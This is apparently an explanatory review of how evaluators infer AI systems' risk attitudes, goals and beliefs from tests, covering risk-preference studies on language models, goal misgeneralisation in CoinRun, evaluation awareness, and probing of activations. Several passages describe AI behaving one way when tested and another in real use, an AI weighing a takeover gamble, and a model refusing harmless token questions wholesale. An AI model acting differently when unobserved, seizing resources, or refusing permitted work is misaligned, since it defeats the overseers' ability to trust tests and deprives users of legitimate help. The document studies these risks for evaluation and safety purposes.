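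The researchers then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, mostly on realistic scenarios such as choosing a crop during a drought. They collected 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value. Two language models from other developers classified the reasoning in these answers without being told which model had written it.

The models could usually do the calculation. Eleven of the 14 stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and outside one model family, miscalculation explained no more than 5% of any model's departures. Older models generally identified the option with the higher average but more often rejected it because of details in the scenario. Newer models often ignored the scenario. Among answers that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o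 to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

Risk-averse answers can be just as stable. In some scenarios, a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closure. Models that avoided the gamble in these scenarios did so however the researchers reworded the prompt, and the certainty equivalent moved by only 1% to 6% of the range of sure amounts. Where a bad outcome just meant less revenue or fewer trips, the certainty equivalent moved by 15% to 24%. Stability therefore shows that a model is applying one procedure consistently, but that procedure could be "maximise the average" or "never cross the threshold".

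If the evaluator wants to predict what the model will do in a new kind of situation, it matters whether the model's answers come from a rule or a preference. A question with two options and explicit probabilities looks like an exercise with a correct answer, and a model trained on many such exercises may treat it as one and calculate the answer. It might not do the same calculation when a risk comes up during a task and nobody has supplied the numbers.

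### Larger stakes

A model that always maximised the expected amount of money would be risk-neutral at any scale. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models behave this way, using gambles that had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times their average value. The average ranged from $10 to $10 million, and the researchers included it in the prompt so the models didn't have to calculate it.

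Four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the uncertainty. That share rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 would have accepted about $7.6 million for certain in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake.

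This is good evidence that the frontier models don't follow expected value as a general policy, even though GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash followed it almost perfectly in the token game. A test with small sums can therefore mislead, because a model that is risk-neutral when managing $1,000 might not be when managing a pension fund.

The researchers don't know why the stakes matter. The models may have picked up a human pattern from their training data, since people also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise. Later training may also have taught the models to be careful when a decision has serious consequences.

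### Risk attitude or diminishing value?

A person may turn down a gamble because they dislike uncertainty or because they have little use for the larger prize. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that economic models often combine these two distinct reasons in a single number, and that their own tests don't separate them.

The diminishing value of money alone could produce much of the stakes effect. Suppose someone with savings of $100,000 maximises expected utility, and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. An even chance of $5 or $15 is worth almost exactly $10 to them, because such small sums barely change their wealth. An even chance of $5 million or $15 million is worth about $8.7 million, which is 13% below the average. Models that had learned how people with ordinary savings value money might answer similarly.

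Choices without uncertainty could help separate the two explanations. An evaluator could ask how much of some other good the model would give up to go from nothing to $5 million, and how much to go from $10 million to $15 million. If the second step is worth much less to the model, diminishing value explains at least part of its caution.

Mikaelson and colleagues argue that neutral results are easier to interpret. They consider it especially strong evidence of risk neutrality if a model maximises the expected number of tokens and there's no reason to think each extra token is worth more than the last. That is reasonable if the model values the tokens at all, but a model that treats the question as arithmetic would give the same answers without caring how many tokens it gets.

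In another scenario, a certainty equivalent can be badly misleading because the model doesn't want the prize. The researchers told each model that it would operate under one of two governance frameworks. The first let the model make a fixed number of decisions per hundred without human review. The second allowed either 80 or 10, with equal probability. When the fixed number was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared it with the gamble's average of 45 and took the gamble.

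Opus 5 chose the first framework even when it guaranteed only 14. Measured by certainty equivalents, this is extreme risk aversion, and it was Opus 5's largest departure from its usual behaviour in any scenario. But its answer included the statement "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake," and described oversight as a way to catch its errors. If that explanation is accurate, Opus 5 was not accepting a worse outcome to avoid uncertainty, because it didn't regard more autonomy as better. Offering it a choice between a guaranteed 14 and a guaranteed 80 would test this. Choosing 14 would show that the method had mistaken a goal for a risk attitude.

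The method fails if the model won't choose. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person. It refused the governance question 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, but only 1% of the time when the guaranteed option came first. The researchers left this model out of their analysis and could not find the cause, because the safety filter gave no reason for its refusals. An evaluator should not count these refusals as caution about the gamble, since the order of the options doesn't change the risk.

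### Who the tokens are for

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens, asking nine models to choose for themselves, for a person, or for another AI system. Five models chose differently depending on the recipient. The table gives certainty equivalents for these five and for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose choices did not vary this way.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
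|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a person. The researchers had asked them to estimate what the person would prefer, and people are usually risk-averse. A model that followed this instruction well would therefore choose more cautiously even if it gave people's losses no more weight than its own. Its choices would then reveal its estimate of people's preferences.

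In a further test, the prompt linked more tokens to something that might matter to an AI system, either extra processor cores or stronger steering of the model's future responses towards helpful behaviour. When Opus 5 was choosing for itself, its certainty equivalent fell by 0.51 tokens with the processor cores and by 1.06 with the steering. GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change. Across all the models and recipients, 20 comparisons showed a reliable change, and in 18 of these the model became more cautious.

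The researchers didn't try to convince the models that they would really receive these things, so the result shows that some models respond to a description of consequences. It doesn't establish that they want processor cores. The prompt also gave no exchange rate between tokens and cores, so a model might have assumed that the first few cores would help more than later ones.

### Is a cautious model cautious everywhere?

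When a model has to judge the danger for itself, a false belief becomes a possible explanation again. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tried to deal with this by recording each participant's estimate of the danger separately from its decision. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks:

- In the drone task, they steered a drone across a grid with walls and an unseen wind.
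- In the triage task, they watched a simulated patient's vital signs and assigned one of five levels of urgency.
- In the investment task, they divided money among three assets with low, medium and high volatility.

Participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 in each task, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). For each participant, they estimated the expected category E(x) at every danger level x, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They defined risk attitude as

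the integral of E(x) from x = 0 to x = 1,

which is the average decision across all levels of danger. Two models can then differ in how dangerous they consider a situation and still have the same risk attitude, if they act alike whenever they report the same danger.

Sun and colleagues ranked six models from most cautious to most aggressive in each of three tasks. They reported that five of the models kept the same order in every task: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. This excludes the sixth model, Grok 4, which was the most cautious in the triage and investment tasks but the most aggressive in the drone task.

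With Grok 4 included, the rankings for triage and investment still match exactly. Agreement between the drone task and either of the others falls to 0.33, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no association. With only six models, chance could easily produce a figure that high. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all three rankings from 0 to 1, drops from 1 to about 0.62. Reporting a perfect pattern after removing the one model that breaks it overstates the evidence, though five models in the same order on all three tasks is still a notable result.

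The drone task is also the weakest of the three at separating belief from decision. Participants rated the danger only after the flight, when the models could see a summary of their collisions and remaining battery. A reckless pilot might therefore report more danger because of crashes its own choices had caused. The measure of caution, which compares moves up or down with moves towards the goal while the wind was blowing, is also questionable. The wind pushed the drone sideways, so moving up or down would not have counteracted it, and some of those moves may have been made only to steer around walls.

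Models may also use the danger scale differently, which would affect all three tasks. Suppose two models think a patient is in the same danger and assign the same urgency, but one rates the danger 80 and the other 60. When the researchers compare them at the same stated number, the first will look more aggressive. If it always uses higher numbers, it will look more aggressive in every task, and the rankings will agree even if the models have identical attitudes to risk. The researchers could check for this by asking the models for the probability of a specific event, such as the patient needing life-saving treatment within an hour, and comparing the answers with what happens in the simulation.

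The six models' risk attitudes fell within a narrow band near the human average, while people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. Sun and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback averages out people's differences. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and six models are too few to show how widely language models vary.

### Choices without reasoning

In all these tests, a model may have reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tried to measure the preference a model has before any reasoning. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios and made each model answer immediately with a single letter. For seven models, they could read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. The difference between the scores for A and B showed how strongly the model favoured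 one portfolio. For the other five, they estimated this from repeated answers.

The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how much the return varies, both in per cent. The researchers assumed that the model's utility for a portfolio was

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where a positive β means risk aversion. The estimate of β was positive for every model, ranging from 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

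Differences of this size can change a decision. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%. The first portfolio scores higher with GPT-4o mini's estimated β of 0.004 (6.0 against 5.0), but the second scores higher with GPT-4o's estimated β of 0.007 (4.2 against 3.0).

These results complicate the idea that models are risk-neutral because they calculate. The prompt stated the expected returns, so finding the highest average took no arithmetic, yet all twelve models gave up some return for safety. The financial subject may explain this. In Mikaelson and colleagues' realistic scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were close to risk-neutral in almost all cases but strongly risk-averse when choosing between pension funds. Advice to invest prudently is common in training text,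 and models may repeat it whether or not they reason first. However, the two studies differed in their questions and had few models in common, so comparing them can't show how reasoning affects models' choices.

Buchanan and Foster also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio that had both a higher return and less risk, and few gave circular rankings of three portfolios. But when the portfolios labelled A and B were identical, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third option that was clearly worse than both also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. The researchers swapped the letters and averaged the results to remove the effect of position, so their estimates describe a tendency across both orders. A user who asks once may get an answer that depends on which portfolio comes first,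 especially when the two are almost equally good.

The theorems that derive utilities from choices require those choices to be consistent. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested the consistency of language models' choices across a wide range of outcomes. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had more coherent preferences, and the value they placed on a lottery was closer to the average utility of its possible results.

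This is compatible with risk aversion about money, because a model can maximise expected utility while valuing each extra dollar less than the last. It is also compatible with the position effects, because a utility function fitted to many answers can be coherent on average even if single answers depend on the order of the options. Mikaelson and colleagues chose not to fit a utility function to their data, because they judged that research so far does not support one stable function for every model.

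### From gambles to actions

Evaluators usually want to know what a model will do as an agent, not just how it answers questions about gambles. For example, they may want to know whether it will take a forbidden shortcut that would probably go unnoticed. Mikaelson and colleagues say that nothing guarantees their results will predict such behaviour, and they leave the question to future work.

There are reasons to expect a model's choices between hypothetical gambles to differ from the risks it takes as an agent. Most people are more cautious with real money than with hypothetical money, and someone who gambles with savings may take no chances with their health. Mikaelson and colleagues cite studies by Katarina Slama and colleagues (2026) and Zhuojun Gu and colleagues (2025) as evidence that language models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with what the models do as agents. A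 model may also answer differently if it recognises an artificial test.

The link between gambles and actions matters for a proposal by the research organisation Forethought to make AI systems risk-averse, so that an AI with the wrong goals would prefer a modest, reliable reward for cooperating with people to a gamble on seizing much more. Suppose an AI can either cooperate and get 1 unit of resources for certain, or try to take resources by force, with a 1% chance of getting 1,000 units and a 99% chance of getting nothing. The attempt yields 10 units on average, so a risk-neutral AI would make it. If the AI's utility is the square root of its resources, the attempt has an expected utility of about 0.32 and cooperation has a utility of 1, so the AI would cooperate.

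A certainty equivalent can suggest how risk-averse an AI would have to be to turn down the attempt. Suppose the AI's utility is a fixed power of the amount it receives, and that it values tokens and resources in the same way. It would turn down the attempt only if its certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of 20 tokens were below about 7.1. Opus 5's certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself, and about 8.0 when the tokens determined how its future responses would be steered. Both are above 7.1, so by this measure it would make the attempt if it wanted the resources.

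However, the experiments give reasons to doubt the assumptions behind that conclusion. Frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, so their answers about 20 tokens may understate their caution about a much larger prize. All of Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles had even odds, but people often treat small probabilities differently from moderate ones. The researchers say gambles with a very low chance of an extreme result may matter most for safety.

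The prize also has to be something the AI wants. If Opus 5 declined to gamble for autonomy because it didn't value autonomy, its answer is weak evidence of how it would gamble for something it did value. In that case, even a guaranteed offer of more autonomy would give it little reason to cooperate.

Buchanan and Foster provide some evidence that developers could train a model to have the right attitude to risk. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, β = 0.0001 and β = 0.0045, and measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios it had not seen in training. Training also nearly eliminated the model's preference for one letter when the portfolios were identical. But they trained and tested the model on the same kind of single-letter choice, so the result doesn't show whether it would be any more cautious when carrying out a task.

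## Does behaviour under test predict behaviour elsewhere?

An evaluator can test a system under only some of the conditions it will meet. The results may not carry over to the rest, even if the system keeps all its skills, because two goals that produce the same behaviour in the tests may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the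 end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but it pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

An agent's score can hide its failure to pursue the intended goal. In later work, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, though it did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right, past it. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels. The difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

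The goals "go right" and "go to the wall" also fit the agent's behaviour equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. A separate network, which estimated future reward during training, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, so anyone relying on it would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

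The researchers also propose a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They calculate whether an agent's path is more probable under many possible goals or under many policies that have no goal. In a small grid world, one agent kept going to the square where its target had been during training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the probability was 7%. But the method needs a sensible list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

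A self-driving car could misgeneralise in the same way. If parked vans were the only things that hid pedestrians in its training, it could learn to slow down only for vans.

### A known goal and an unknown model of the world

In CoinRun, an observer could easily be wrong about the agent's goal. In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, the evaluator knows the goal and has complete statistics from training, but still can't predict which treatment the system will choose after a change. Bellot and colleagues assume that the system always chooses what its internal model rates best, and that its beliefs about what each action leads to in training are exactly right.

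The example has five equally common types of patient, which neither the system nor the evaluator can tell apart. Treatment 1 works for three types and treatment 0 for two, so the system prescribes treatment 1. Patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a target level. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level. The table shows which treatments work under two internal models that the system might have.

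| Patient type | Already at target level? | Before the second drug | After it, model A | After it, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 only | 1 only | 1 only |
| 2 | No | 1 only | Neither | 0 only |
| 3 | No | 0 only | 1 only | 0 only |
| 4 | Yes | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | No | Neither | 1 only | 0 only |

The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, so the models make the same predictions for them. Nobody has observed the other three types at the target level, so no data constrain the models' predictions for those types. A system with model A will keep prescribing treatment 1, and a system with model B will switch to treatment 0.

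The data still limit what the system can believe. Patients already at the target level make up 40% of the total, and treatment 1 works for all of them, so the system must expect treatment 1 to work for between 40% and 100% of patients after the change. Treatment 0 works for half of these patients, so its success rate must be between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't rule out either treatment.

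In general, the evaluator can rule out an action d* if, and only if, some other action d satisfies

P_d(z and success) > P_d*(z and success) + 1 − P_d*(z).

Here z is the new condition, and each P is a frequency observed in training under the action named in the subscript. The left side is the lowest success rate d could have after the change, and the right side is the highest d* could have. A longer version of the formula accounts for anything else the system observes before it decides.

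Suppose instead that 90 of every 100 patients were already at the target level, and that treatment 1 worked for 80 of those 90 and treatment 0 worked for 30. After the change, treatment 1 must work for at least 80% of patients and treatment 0 for at most 40%. The evaluator can then be certain that the system won't choose treatment 0, without looking inside it.

Behaviour under test is most useful for predicting behaviour elsewhere when the change makes a familiar condition more common. A car that met parked vans on most of its training streets is easier to predict on a street lined with them than a car that rarely met any. Bellot and colleagues prove that evaluators can set tighter limits on what a system might do by observing it in environments where an experimenter has already fixed some of the conditions that will change. But if the system receives no information about the change except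 that it has happened, the evaluator can't rule out any action.

The limits loosen, but don't disappear, when the assumptions are only roughly true. Under the original assumptions, the system could believe that treatment 1 is at most 40 percentage points less successful than treatment 0 after the change. If its beliefs about the training environment can be wrong by up to 10 points, the figure rises to about 55. The system might also have learned a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did. If the substitute counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the figure is at most 64 points.

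### What behaviour shows about expected harm

The same kind of data also limits how much harm a system can expect to cause. Bellot and colleagues count a patient as harmed if they would have recovered under a default treatment but don't recover under the chosen one. Let a be the proportion of patients who recover under the chosen treatment and b the proportion who recover under the default. The proportion that the system expects to harm is then

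at least max(0, b − a) and at most min(b, 1 − a).

If fewer patients recover under the chosen treatment than would have under the default, the chosen treatment must have harmed at least as many patients as the difference. It can harm only patients whom the default would have cured and it does not. These limits follow from the paper's definition of harm. The limits printed in the theorem, max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b), are instead those for the proportion of patients who would recover under both treatments.

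Before the second drug, treatment 1 worked for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. With treatment 0 as the default, the system could expect treatment 1 to harm from 0% to 40% of patients. If doctors measure blood pressure before treatment, the evaluator can calculate these limits separately for each blood pressure group. Treatment 1 always works for patients at the target level, so it harms none of them. Each treatment works for a third of the other patients, so treatment 1 harms at most a third of that group, or 20% of all patients.

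For the car beside the parked van, the limits are much closer together. In the earlier figures, a child who steps out has a 50% chance of serious injury at 40 km/h and a 5% chance at 20 km/h. If the car believes these figures and the slow pass is the default, it must expect that between 45% and 50% of children who step out would be seriously injured on the fast pass but not on the slow one. We can therefore infer precisely what the car expects, but not how much weight it gives to those injuries.

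The paper's introduction says that behaviour alone can't reveal how much harm an AI thinks it causes. The theorem supports the weaker claim that behaviour usually can't reveal the exact amount. Behaviour can show that a system expects to cause no harm only if the default never succeeds or the chosen action never fails.

It is also hard to prove that a system expects to harm anyone if it maximises the outcome in question. Such a system chooses an action over the default only if the action is at least as successful on average, so b − a is never positive and the lower limit on the harm is always zero. The evaluator can still put an upper limit on it.

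### When behaviour depends on signs of a test

Bellot and colleagues' agent does not treat a test differently from ordinary use. If a system might do so, Santos-Grueiro's theorem implies that passing the tests shows only that it belongs to a class of policies that comply under test, some of which may not comply elsewhere. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the system in only a finite set of interactions.
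- The possible explanations of its behaviour include policies that respond to signs of a test.
- At least two of these explanations predict identical behaviour in every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, each possible set of test results is as likely under one explanation as under the other. Therefore, no analysis of the results can do better than chance at telling the two explanations apart, however many times the evaluator repeats the tests.

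The theorem applies if some feature of the tests affects what the system does, even if the system doesn't know it is being tested and doesn't intend to deceive. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that must cross a grid without touching lava. The bridge always had blue guardrails in the tests, but only half the time in ordinary use. One policy avoided the lava in both settings, while the other took a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce. Over 100,000 runs, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time in the tests and the second failed 0.008%. In ordinary use, their failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

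He also used a small language model to show that a system can comply perfectly when an explicit signal indicates a test and behave differently without that signal. Both demonstrations show that such policies are possible, but not how often they arise in practice.

His paper also contains a more encouraging result. A system's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use only to the extent that it can tell them apart:

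V ≤ √(2 × I).

V is the largest difference between tests and ordinary use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. I is the information, in nats, that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in. If the best possible guess from those observations is right 55% of the time, the probability of a dangerous action can differ by at most about 10 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. If it is right 75% of the time, the limit is about 50 points. Making tests harder to recognise therefore makes their results more reliable, although even a 10-point difference could be disastrous if the action is dangerous enough.

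### How well language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness here means that a system's behaviour depends on signs of testing. It is easier to measure whether a system can recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether a user would rely on the output or an evaluator would score it. They chose the most effective questions for each model separately.

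The study reports each model's AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest model scored highest. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. The study did not include later models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which would probably score higher if the trend continued.

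By the reasoning behind Santos-Grueiro's limit, an AUROC of 0.89 means that a system acting on the same cues could make the probability of some action differ by at least 53 percentage points between tests and real use. A system would often have less information than the models in the study, because they saw transcripts of what had already happened, whereas a system has to act before its task is finished.

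The scores also depend on where the transcripts of real use come from. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in ratings, enough to change the tested models' ranking.

A model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider the possibility otherwise, or might not act on it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, provided that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. They also cite evidence that models sometimes raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. In other studies, safety-relevant behaviour changed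 when researchers altered the internal signals associated with test recognition, which is stronger evidence that recognition can affect what a model does.

### Which rival explanations deserve attention?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem depends mainly on its third assumption. If two explanations predict the same behaviour in every test, it follows almost immediately that the tests can't separate them. The same reasoning would apply to any finite evidence. For example, no number of test drives before 1 March 2031 can rule out that a car will start ignoring pedestrians on that date, but we don't worry about this because nothing in a normal development process would produce such a car. Santos-Grueiro accepts that his result is conditional, and that knowing how a system generalises could rule out some of the rival explanations.

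In practice, how well passing a test predicts behaviour elsewhere depends on how plausible the rival explanations were beforehand. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 60% chance that a car avoids harm everywhere, a 39% chance that it is careless everywhere, and a 1% chance that it is careful only in tests. The car then passes a set of tests that a careless car would certainly fail. The probability that it avoids harm everywhere rises to 98%. If the starting figures had been 60%, 20% and 20%, it would have risen only to 75%. The tests rule out the careless car in both cases, but they can't change the ratio between the other two possibilities, because both cars would pass, so evidence about that ratio has to come from somewhere else.

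*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a CoinRun agent that trained on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and then went for coins anywhere in the level. A rule such as "seek the coin near the end, but run right everywhere else" would have earned the same reward in training, but the agent did not learn it. Training therefore doesn't pick at random from all the policies that fit, and many of the rival policies that the theorem allows may be very unlikely.

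Training doesn't always favour the goal the developers intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

### Varied tests, monitoring and knowledge of training

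Evaluators can rule out some rival explanations by separating features that always occurred together in training. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This showed that the agent was mostly following colour rather than shape, which nobody could have worked out from the reward alone. For the car that slows beside vans, the evaluator could test whether it also slows beside hedges, bins and parked buses.

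Knowing the training data helps an evaluator choose these tests, because it shows which features always appeared together. Developers can also make the training more varied. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it in the tests.

If a system might respond to signs of testing, the evaluator should vary those signs too, for example by presenting the same danger with and without the blue guardrails and checking whether the behaviour changes. For language models, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 that evaluators take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This makes the test resemble real use, but it doesn't remove every clue. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of such conversations, how test-like the conversations seemed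 still depended on which model had written the original.

Unannounced monitoring avoids this problem because it observes real use. If the system can't detect any difference between monitored and unmonitored trips, then I is zero, and Santos-Grueiro's limit implies that the system can't behave differently when monitored. This argument applies only to the trips from which the monitored ones were randomly sampled. Results from before a software update may not hold after it, because an update can change the system's behaviour, as one did when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses.

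Monitoring is also poor at finding rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 trips, an evaluator would have to monitor about 30,000 randomly chosen trips. By then, the agent would, on average, have failed about three times in the monitored trips and many more times in the rest. Evaluators still need staged tests for dangers that are too rare or too serious to wait for.

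Training records can help the evaluator judge how likely it is that a system is careful only in tests. This is more plausible if the developers rewarded caution only in situations that were easy to recognise as tests. But evaluation awareness can also develop without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. They also cite Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya's finding that, during training that aimed only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed. So if the records show no reward for behaving differently in tests, such behaviour is less likely but still possible.

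## Can looking inside the system settle what behaviour leaves open?

When tests leave several explanations of a system's behaviour open, an evaluator may find further evidence inside the system. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. Anyone with full access to the network can record these and train a probe, a much smaller model that predicts some fact from them, such as the system's estimate of an obstacle's position. Probes work even on deep networks, which the tool for querying a car's program can't handle.

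### Decoding an agent's map

Arghal and colleagues sent an agent across text-based grids and found that it made more mistakes as the grids got larger and had more walls. They used probes to find out whether it made these mistakes because it had a wrong picture of the grid. The agent ran on OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B and could see the whole grid. They recorded the model's activations just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning. Given these activations and a cell's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The predictions for all the cells made up a decoded map.

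The best probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. It labelled the goal's true cell as the goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but often gave neighbouring cells the same label. Its top prediction for the position of the agent or the goal was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids. It was worse at locating walls.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. The share was 88.4% on grids with few walls and 37.4% on mazes. Many of the mistakes therefore look like sensible moves by an agent that was slightly wrong about its own location or the goal's.

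Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the agent has only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. The real grid explained about 87% of the agent's moves, compared with 82.5% for the decoded map, so the agent evidently had information that the probe missed. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the real grid, but the extra positions also make it easier for any move to count as correct.

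Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves together. Its accuracy on the first move was 41.5% using activations recorded before the agent reasoned and 66.5% using those recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It rarely predicted long sequences correctly. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% afterwards. An evaluator should therefore probe for an agent's beliefs about its surroundings before it reasons, and for its next move afterwards.

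These probes located a goal that the researchers had given the agent, but none measured how much the agent valued anything. In another version of the task, the grid contained a useless key, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves in that version were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games. It may have had a false belief about what the key was for, or been drawn to keys whatever it believed, and a map of where things are can't show which.

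### Separating perceived danger from harm weight

If the car holds its speed beside the parked van, we can infer only that H × q is less than 12 seconds, where H is the weight the car gives to harm and q is the probability it assigns to a child stepping out. If the driver is a learned system with no explicit planner to read, a probe might provide an estimate of q.

The probe would need to be accurate on an absolute scale to give a harm weight. If its reading of q is ten times too high, the bound on H will be ten times too low. Comparisons still work if every reading is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the car slows beside one van and holds its speed beside another, although slowing would cause the same delay and the probe gives the same reading for both. Perceived danger can't explain the difference, so the evaluator should look for a fixed rule or a difference in what the car values.

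A probe could also help distinguish the impatient car from the short-sighted one, whose planner ignores whatever its sensors can't detect. If the probe showed that the car's planner represented substantial danger behind the van, that would count against short-sightedness. Finding no such representation would be weaker evidence for short-sightedness, because the information may be there in a form the probe can't use. In the grid study, a simpler type of probe classified only 39.1% of cells correctly, while the best one classified 75.7% correctly.

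That study also did not examine the agent's beliefs about things it could not see. When the researchers concealed parts of the grid, their agent backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends, as did the more capable GPT-5.1. They left this case for future work, although it is the one most like a child hidden behind a van.

Probes can already extract information about danger from learned driving systems. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to predict serious failures in simulated driving from a system's representations of the road, the car and other road users. On one system, the probe predicted failures two seconds ahead with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a method based on consistency over time.

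The probe would make a useful alarm, but it doesn't clearly measure what the car believes. The researchers trained it on actual failures, so it learned to use anything in the activations that predicts one. A network might represent a narrow gap and a high speed without representing the combination as dangerous, and the probe could still predict the crash. Before calling the probe's output a belief, an evaluator should check that what the probe detects affects how the car drives.

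### Does the system use what the probe finds?

One way to check is steering, which means adding a pattern to a network's activations while it runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tried this with a known feature of human gambling, that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less once they have settled it. Walsh and Barkett found a pattern in the language model Gemma 3 4B that distinguished settled outcomes from paper ones, including in prompts they had not used to find it.

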